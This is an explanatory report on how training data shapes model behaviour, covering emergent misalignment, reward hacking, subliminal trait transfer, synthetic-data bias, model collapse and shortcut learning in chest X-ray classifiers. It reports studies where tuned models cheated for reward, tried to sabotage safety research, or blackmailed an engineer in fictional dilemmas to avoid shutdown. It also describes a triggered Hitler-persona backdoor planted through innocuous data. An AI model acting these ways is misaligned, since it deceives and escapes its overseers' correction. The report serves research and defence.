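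Dubiński and colleagues describe another dataset from that paper, which contains 90 questions and answers about personal matters such as a favourite composer (Wagner). Each answer is harmless on its own, but together they match Adolf Hitler's biography. The 90 examples shared an unusual formatting instruction and were mixed with about 3,000 ordinary ones. The tuned GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but when a question carried the formatting instruction, it identified itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of general questions. Reviewing the examples one at a time would not have revealed the slant, which exists only in the set as a whole. A later section describes traits that pass between models through data with even less visible content.

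### Learning to cheat for a reward

In the experiments above, the model imitates answers that somebody could read before training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers during training. If the checker that scores them has a loophole, the model can learn to get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the side effects of learning to cheat in training at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from the company's training process. The model learned to cheat on the tasks and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. Further training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but some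 misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the side effects. As in the requested-code control, the behaviour was the same and only its apparent meaning changed. The method also shares that control's weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that this kind of instruction can leave behind misalignment that reappears when a prompt uses similar wording, though less of it when the model trains on its own answers.

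A reviewer could read every task in such a training set and find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the checker.

*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), reported wider misalignment after tuning on written examples of cheating at harmless tasks. Some of that misalignment may simply reflect damage to the model's general abilities. *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, by Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), later reported that a GPT-4.1 tuned on this dataset scored 20 points lower on school mathematics problems than before.

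These experiments don't show how often ordinary tuning has such effects. Researchers built the datasets to contain a fault, and in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, which used real tasks, they supplied the knowledge of how to cheat. Schreiber and Goldstein's figure of two models out of 12 applies to models given the same bad data, so it can't be used to estimate the share of real tuning projects that go wrong. To estimate that share, researchers would need to sample the datasets that developers actually use and test the resulting models with suitable cues. Extrapolating from the experiments could overstate or understate the problem, because real data usually contain fewer bad examples, but developers are also less likely to look for their effects. A later section covers reports from models in use, including Claude Opus 4.7.

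### Does the model adopt a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation. A base model learns to continue texts by many kinds of people, so it must be able to represent many personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each tuning example is evidence about what that assistant is like. Somebody who slips flaws into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious or careless than somebody who doesn't, so training on examples of this makes the assistant more malicious or careless in general.

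One can write this idea as Bayes' rule. Let $m$ be a malicious character and $h$ a helpful one, and let $y$ be the answer to a request $x$. Then

$$\frac{P(m \mid x, y)}{P(h \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(m)}{P(h)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, m)}{P(y \mid x, h)}.$$

If nobody asked for insecure code, the last fraction is large, because a helpful programmer would rarely write it. If the user did ask, both characters would write it, so the fraction is close to 1 and the example is weak evidence about character. This fits the control well. The formula also suggests how harmless examples can add up. If each of the 90 biographical answers were only 1.2 times as likely from Hitler as from the usual assistant (an invented figure), and the answers counted as independent evidence, together they would multiply the odds in favour of Hitler by $1.2^{90}$, or about 13 million. Tuning does not literally perform this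 calculation, so the formula indicates only the direction of the effect.

In a 2025 study of GPT-4o cited by Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that became more active after tuning on bad data. Strengthening the feature produced more misaligned answers and suppressing it produced fewer. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters, which suggests that tuning drew on something the model already had. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that traits such as flattery, when tuned in one subject, also appear in others.

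Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that ordinary learning from data is a better description. A model that learns something from examples usually applies it most strongly to similar inputs, and they set out to show that misalignment behaves the same way. They took 822 prompts from real conversations, each of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt $x$ they recorded the untuned model's activations $a(x)$, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text, and compared them with the average $\mu$ for the tuning prompts:

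$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(a(x), \mu).$$

A small $d$ means that the untuned model already represents the prompt much as it represents the tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the tuning data tended to get more harmful answers after tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 after tuning, compared with −0.07 before. The −0.73 is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the link for any single prompt is probably weaker. For the datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem.

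Li and colleagues then compared tuned models with untuned ones that they had instructed to be evil. Harmfulness fell with distance in all four cases for the tuned models. For the instructed models, the correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged close to zero but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Li and colleagues conclude that tuning does not give models a general evil persona.

This is good evidence against the idea that the model adopts one character everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the persona explanation in general, because a model might learn to adopt a character only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. Distance also predicts where the bad answers will appear but not what they will contain, so it does not explain why insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis, or old bird names to an outdated count of states.

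An experiment could separate the explanations by tuning models on two datasets that have the same format and the same distance from the test questions, but whose answers imply different characters. If each tuned model misbehaved in keeping with its implied character, that would support the persona account. If the implied character made no difference, ordinary learning would be enough to explain the behaviour. The requested-code control comes close to this test and favours the persona account, but it also changes how much the model has to learn. A model asked for flawed code is already likely to write it, so those examples have a lower loss, and tuning on them may change the weights less. A cleaner experiment would also match the two datasets on their loss before tuning.

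Li and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the implied character and changing the format. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average. They also looked for the direction in the activations that separates misaligned answers from good ones. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were very similar (a cosine of 0.77), while those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model tuned on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with a single bad character behind all the cases.

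A real character should also give compatible answers to a repeated question. Graham and colleagues asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and grouped the answers into positions so that no speaker could sincerely hold two at once. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the effective number of positions is $e^H$, where $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Commercial models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, while the tuned models ranged from roughly 1.2 to 2.5. When the researchers asked the insecure-code model who it was, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities. The "Hitler" model was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was, which looks more like an association with the name than a character who holds views.

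Marks and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that a model may try to portray a coherent character and do it badly. That may well be true, especially of models that tuning has damaged, but it makes the persona account harder to refute. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), however, finds that emergent misalignment broadly shifts what a model internally represents as true, while tuning a model to play a character can leave this almost unchanged. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to be deeper than a change of style, even if "character" is not quite the right word for what changes.

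The evidence supports a mixture. Similarity to the tuning data largely determines where a side effect appears, and the implied character helps to explain what form it takes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) suggests that the spread is at least regular. It compares how often a tuned trait appears inside the tuned subject ($r_{\text{in}}$) and outside it ($r_{\text{out}}$). For each pair of subjects, the results from five models fall near a single line,

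$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A developer who knew the line could estimate the side effect from the behaviour inside the subject, but would first have to know which trait to measure.

### Training that carries over too little

Training often fails to generalise as widely as developers intend. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the earlier safety training had used plain chat, and its effects had not carried over well to situations where the model uses software tools.

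The team first tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test, but this cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have wrongly thought the problem almost solved.

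Another dataset, in which the assistant advises users facing ethical dilemmas, achieved the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It also did better on the wider audit, even though its examples look much less like the test. These results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of its values, the rate was 19 per cent. Both versions cover the same dilemmas, so they would look the same in a record that listed only the dataset's subject and size.

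The difficulty seems to be common. Lindsey (2026), in the company's later *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible with the insecure-code experiments. In both, the effects of tuning were limited, but the limits did not match the subject the developers had in mind. Those limits can also depend on data from an earlier stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how an assistant should behave, then gave them identical tuning, and the models ended up with different values. A developer who tunes somebody else's model may therefore have a complete record of the added examples and still lack information needed to predict their effects.

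## Experiments with training data written by other models

When another model writes the training data, a student model can pick up traits that no example shows. In the tuning sets in the previous section, a reader could see the flawed code, the old bird names or the biographical answers, even if their effects were hard to foresee. Developers increasingly tune on data written by models, as the Olmo team did for most of its example answers.

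### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published a later version of the study in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, saying that it loved owls. They asked this teacher to continue lists of numbers and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before tuning, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

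Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues also tuned teacher models to be broadly misaligned, and students trained on those teachers' number lists became misaligned too, even though the team had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) questions whether the animal experiments show a real preference. A student that keeps naming owls may have acquired the teacher's liking for them, or may just have become more likely to mention them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that a student that has learned to prefer cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which favours a real preference.

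### Paraphrases that keep the meaning fixed

Few developers tune a model on lists of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as how microscopes work. One teacher had a system prompt saying it loved dolphins, and the other had none. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words linked to dolphins. The team then tuned two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, each on 10,000 paraphrases from one of the teachers.

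The student whose teacher was prompted to love dolphins chose them 19.1 percentage points more often than the other student. The same procedure gave a difference of 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves. The difference for owls was 3.6 points, which could be chance. Both students trained on rewordings of the same sentences about microscopes, so the teacher's system prompt probably caused the differences. The sentences in both datasets were accurate, so a reviewer who read them might not have noticed any bias.

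The trait also passed to the student when the sentences contradicted it. The dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, and its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than a student of the neutral teacher. A further automated check found that the teachers had softened or reversed fewer than 0.5 per cent of the insults, but people reviewed only the paraphrases it flagged, so slight differences in meaning may remain. The insults also did little to counteract the trait, since training on them did not reduce the preference for dolphins in the neutral teacher's student.

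### When the trait passes and when it does not

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model for the effect to occur. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when they do, but that it can pass between different models when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects. Gisler and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with different models, associations with the trait had survived the filter, so a careful reader might have noticed them.

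The model that writes training data and the model trained on it often meet the condition of sharing a base, because it is convenient for developers to have a model write or edit data for its own next version. In Anthropic's work on fictional dilemmas, for example, Claude rewrote the answers used to tune Claude models.

The effect of the tuning method is less clear. Most of the experiments on open-weight models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex a change it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at an intermediate rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that the effect is fragile. But these limits depend partly on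 the training settings. The trait can pass at low and high ranks, and when all the weights are trained, if the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) suits the rank and the training data has many more distinct examples.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends heavily on the prompt. They tuned the Qwen model on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt throughout. The student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt, but in 12.9 per cent when the prompt was removed, not far above the untuned model's 8.9 per cent. A tester who left out the system prompt would therefore have missed most of the change. Similarly, testers of the poisonous-recipe model would have needed to mention a fishing trip to find its fault.

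### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation, which they call log-linearity. Let $s$ be a system prompt, $p$ a user's prompt and $r$ a response. Their hypothesis is that each system prompt corresponds to a vector (a list of numbers) $\phi(s)$, and each training example to a vector $\psi(p,r)$, such that

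$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p,r) \rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. About 10,000 entries are enough for a fair approximation. If $\varnothing$ stands for an empty system prompt, the effect of the instruction "you love owls" on the probability of a response is

$$\Delta = \log \Pr[r \mid p, s] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\ \psi(p,r) \rangle.$$

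The instruction is a direction, and $\Delta$ measures how far an example points that way. "I love owls" points strongly in the owl-loving direction. A list of numbers barely does, but its $\Delta$ will tend to be slightly positive if an owl-loving teacher wrote it. The average of $\Delta$ over a teacher's own responses equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is never negative.

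According to *Lecture 20* (Syla and Li, 2026), notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, tuning a model on $n$ examples moves it roughly in the direction of the sum $\sum_i \psi(p_i, r_i)$. The unrelated parts of the examples largely cancel out, while a small component that the examples share keeps growing.

Some invented numbers illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose each example pushes the student towards owls by 0.05 on average, with random variation of 1 in either direction. This push is too small to detect in one example. Over 10,000 independent examples, the pushes add up to about 500, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the number of examples, to about 100, so the bias can be detected in the total, as with the biographical answers.

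If this account is right, a teacher can pass on a trait through data it did not write. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on existing preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They used a model with a chosen system prompt to score the pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and trained other models on them without the system prompt. One student began to answer in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. Others acquired preferences or took on an "evil ruler" persona. According to the abstract of their paper, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same selection works on models with different architectures. The slant came entirely from which examples the researchers kept, so a complete record of who wrote the answers would not have revealed it.

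Blank and colleagues locate the trait inside the network. They record the model's activations $h$ on many unrelated prompts $x$, with the trait's system prompt and with a neutral one, and take the average difference:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

Adding such a vector to a model's activations, known as steering, can produce the trait without any instruction. When the researchers removed $v$ from the teacher while it wrote number lists, the lists passed on almost none of the trait. Adding $v$ to a model with no trait in its system prompt made that model's lists pass on the trait. Tuning had given the student a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the student's new preference.

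The account also helps predict which traits will pass to students. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer those whose steering vector most strongly changed the original model's stated favourite (a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen). Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not learn to prefer them.

Both accounts treat a trait as a direction in which the data push the student, but they seem to disagree about whether traits transfer between different models. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that different models represent examples in roughly the same way, so a trait should transfer. Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector has some effects common to all models and others specific to one model. A filter that leaves only numbers removes most of the common effects, and only a student with the same base model can respond to the rest.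 In their tests, steering a model usually helped it predict number lists it had generated with the trait, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

The difference in data may explain the disagreement. Aden-Ali and colleagues used varied, ordinary text, which has much more room than number lists for slants that many models respond to. The finding that broad subjects make transfer between models easier fits this explanation. Nobody has yet tested it by varying the richness of the text while keeping the trait, the two models and the training method the same. Until somebody does, developers should not assume that a teacher from another model family is safe.

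### Social bias from filtered stories and code

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether social prejudice can pass between models in the same way as a harmless fondness for dolphins. They gave each teacher model a stereotype, such as that Muslims are dangerous or that poor people are lazy, and had it write stories and code. They then filtered out every example that mentioned the group, even indirectly.

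The researchers measured the students' bias with BBQ, a set of questions about situations that do not give enough information for an answer. One asks who probably planted a bomb, and the only correct response is that it is unknown. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \beta \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times 100,$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the model leans towards the stereotyped answer. A model that always answers "unknown" scores zero. The table gives the rise in this score over the untuned model, averaged over four stereotypes.

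| Student | Tuned on stories | Tuned on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.4 | 5.5 |

These figures use the highest rise Cho and colleagues found for each stereotype at any stage of training, so they overstate what a developer who chose the stage in advance would typically see. After the third pass through the stories, for instance, Llama's average rise was 21.6 points. With code, the rise was 13.2 points after the third pass and 4.5 after the sixth. Tuning on mathematical solutions produced no meaningful rise, perhaps because there is little freedom in how to write a solution.

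When an unaltered teacher without a stereotype wrote the stories, Llama's score rose by only 0.9 points, so the peaks do not explain the result for stories. The bias also appeared outside the multiple-choice test. In Llama's free answers, the share that a judging model rated as biased against poor people rose by 61.6 points, from 18.8 per cent. Teachers with the opposite belief, that poor people are diligent, produced a change of less than five points. This suggests that the data mostly strengthened associations the student had learned in its original training.

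Standard tests would probably have missed the change, since Cho and colleagues report that the students largely kept their general abilities in science, mathematics and programming. Even a test of religious bias could miss it if the tester looked only at the average. In one Llama student, bias against Muslims rose by 31.7 points while bias against the seven other groups in the religion category fell by an average of 3.0, so the mean over all eight groups would have risen by only about 1.3.

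The effect here also depended on which model wrote the data. Stories from a Mistral-family teacher raised Mistral's bias by an average of 19.3 points, compared with 6.6 for stories from a Llama teacher. Stories from an OLMo-family teacher raised OLMo's score by 13.5 points, while stories from a Llama teacher lowered it by 2.7. Anyone who can influence how training data are written or selected could exploit such effects.

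Cho and colleagues also tried to detect the slant before training, using the log-linear formula. For each example they calculated $\Delta$ with the suspected stereotype as the system prompt, then averaged over the dataset to get $\bar\Delta_{\text{target}}$. They did the same with 20 neutral sentences of similar form, such as one about volcanoes. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 20 neutral averages, the screening score is

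$$z = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{target}} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

and they flagged any dataset with $z > 3$.

The score flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. With only 12 neutral datasets, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 22 per cent, by the same calculation as for rare faults in an earlier section. Cho and colleagues say that the score detects strongly transmitted biases best, and it did flag all six datasets with the religious stereotype. But it flagged only one of the six with the gender stereotype, even though that had the second-largest average effect on the students. The method also requires a tester to know which bias to look for and to have a suitable model for the scoring. (A later section covers other ways of predicting behaviour from data.)

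### How rare cases disappear

Even if a teacher model has no unwanted traits, training on its data can make rare cases disappear. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model trains on the output of the one before. They call the result model collapse. The models first lose information about unlikely events, and eventually their output may bear little resemblance to the original data.

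Sampling alone can cause the loss. A model's output can miss a rare case just as a test can miss a rare fault. By the same formula, a dataset of 1,000 examples has about a 37 per cent chance of missing a case that occurs once in 1,000. If the case is missing and the next model learns the dataset's proportions exactly, that model will give the case a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Common cases are very unlikely to be lost this way in any one generation. Real models also make errors of their own, which can speed up the loss or partly offset it.

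Shumailov and colleagues tested this by tuning a small language model on Wikipedia text, having it write a dataset of the same size, tuning the next model on that dataset, and so on. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was most likely to produce. As errors built up, they also produced some text that the first model would never have produced. The researchers generated text with a method that favours likely continuations, which probably made the output narrow faster. When they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data at every generation, performance fell only slightly.

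Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually keep their old data. The researchers trained successive generations of small language models on children's stories. The error on held-out stories kept rising when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but it stayed the same or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

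They also prove a version of this for linear models. Measured in units of the first model's error, the error after $n$ generations is about $n$ if new data replace old. If data accumulate, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the pool and contributes about $1/i^2$, so the total stays below

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{i^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

After ten generations the two figures are 10 and about 1.55.

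Keeping the original data therefore limits the damage, but some rare cases can still be lost even when the average error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating the data only slowed the rise in error. The later models still varied major features but seemed to have stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on the real data.

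Tuning can have a similar effect on skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tuned a Llama model on accumulated synthetic data. They used its answers to school mathematics problems to estimate its mastery of separate skills. The model improved at some skills it was already good at, such as solving problems about money, and got worse at some it was bad at, such as algebra.

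People about whom there was little data to begin with are likely to lose the most. A second 2026 position paper, *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, makes this argument about communities whose languages have little text online. Generated text can easily swamp a small body of real writing. Filters meant to remove generated text may make the problem worse if they mistake uncommon but authentic language for machine output.

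### What a provenance record would need to contain

To distinguish the two sets of paraphrases in Gisler and colleagues' experiment, a dataset's record would have to include the exact model that wrote each batch, its base model, and its system prompt and tuning at the time. The dataset's subject and size would not be enough, as with the two versions of Anthropic's dilemma answers. With the fuller record, a developer could check whether the teacher and student share a base model, and could test the teacher for unwanted traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the teacher may still work where inspecting the content fails.

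The teacher models named for Olmo come from other model families, so the kind of transfer seen with number lists is less likely, but transfer through ordinary text could still happen.

The record would also have to cover how the training examples were selected. The Spanish-speaking student trained on a subset of existing answers, so it would be useful to record the rule for choosing that subset, the model that scored the answers, and that model's system prompt, and to keep a copy of the answers left out. This information matters just as much when people wrote all the answers.

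To judge whether rare cases may have been lost, a developer would need to know what share of the training data came from models, how many generations of models separate that share from human writing or real observations, and whether the original data is still included. Counting rare groups before and after each step would show a loss directly, but only if someone had decided which groups to count.

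Even a full record can list only the traits that somebody has found in the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own, so a test for the listed trait may be too narrow. Transfer can also differ between batches from the same teacher. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the seed used in training. A harmless result from one batch is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if their entries in the record are identical.

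## Medical systems that learned the source of the data

Researchers have documented hidden bias in classifiers most thoroughly in medical imaging. Several large collections of X-rays are public, so independent teams can train models on the same images and test them on images from elsewhere. Three of the best-known studies use the same collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency.

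These studies report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined the NIH images with 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. The team trained one model on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images as an outside test.

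| Trained on | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | not applicable | 0.815 |

When the two hospitals are scored separately, the model trained on both collections reached 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. It seems far better than the others only when the hospitals are scored together. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which does not help identify which patients within a hospital are ill.

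The model could easily tell the hospitals apart. A network the team trained to identify an X-ray's source was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

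Training a model for a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 per cent on the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department. The researchers realised only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

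Comparing scores between hospitals can show that a model does worse at another hospital, but not why. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because the Mount Sinai labelling program counted a case as pneumonia when the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Either difference could change a model's score even if the model used no shortcut.

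### How pooling creates a shortcut

The effect of disease rates is easy to calculate for a "model" that ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. Let $a$ be the share of all pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of all other cases that do. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

$$a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b).$$

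If the two hospitals have the same disease rate, then $a = b$ and the result is 0.5. In the pooled collection, $a$ is about 0.915 and $b$ about 0.201, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images, higher than either single-hospital model scored on images from its own hospital.

To test whether a real model would exploit such a difference, they built five training pools of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every pool, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

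| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH (%) | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the model scored on the pooled test, but its score in Indiana did not improve. Because the researchers set the rates themselves, this is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original comparison. It is less clear how much the shortcut hurt performance in Indiana, because the images from there included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95 per cent intervals for the Indiana scores overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced pool and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most uneven one.

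Pooling can sometimes help. In the first experiment, the model trained on both hospitals also had the highest score in Indiana, though again with a wide margin of error. But a developer who adds a second hospital's data and sees the AUC rise from 0.80 to 0.93 may believe that the model has learned much more about pneumonia than it has.

### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

In 2020, developers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on X-rays had few positive images, and many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models on data combined in this way to see what they would learn. The positive images were 408 X-rays other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH collection.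 Every difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis exactly, as in the version of the ship example where camera A took all the military photographs and no others.

For comparison, the team built a dataset that seemed safer, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. The models scored an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from their own dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other one. They lost roughly half their advantage over guessing, and the Spanish data did not prevent this. The negative images in the Spanish dataset came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positive ones came from several hospitals. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar loss on images from unfamiliar sources and lists X-ray machines and patient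 positioning among the likely causes.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Recognizing that reliance on the diaphragm is suspicious requires knowing how radiologists diagnose COVID-19.

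A highlighted region only suggests what the model relies on, so the researchers altered some images by hand. In one pair, they replaced the left-right marker in a negative image with the marker from a positive one. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the predicted probability from about one in a million to about one half. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, the effect was rarely as large. The opposite marker swap lowered the positive image's log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a very high probability of COVID-19, so the model had evidently learned more than one cue.

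The team also tested other explanations for the poor scores on outside data. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

Even the scores from outside hospitals may overstate how well these models detect COVID-19. A network can recognise a patient's sex in images from a new hospital almost as well as in images from the hospitals it was trained on. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both places, a model that has learned to recognise men will keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that a test at another hospital may not be enough to expose a shortcut.

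DeGrave and colleagues reproduced the published methods rather than testing the original models. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one of them.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

Some shortcuts are present in nearly every hospital. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that was trained on the NIH images and detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain.

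The NIH labels do not mention drains, so the radiologist labelled by hand which collapsed-lung cases in the test set had one. Eighty per cent did. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore performed worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually out of danger.

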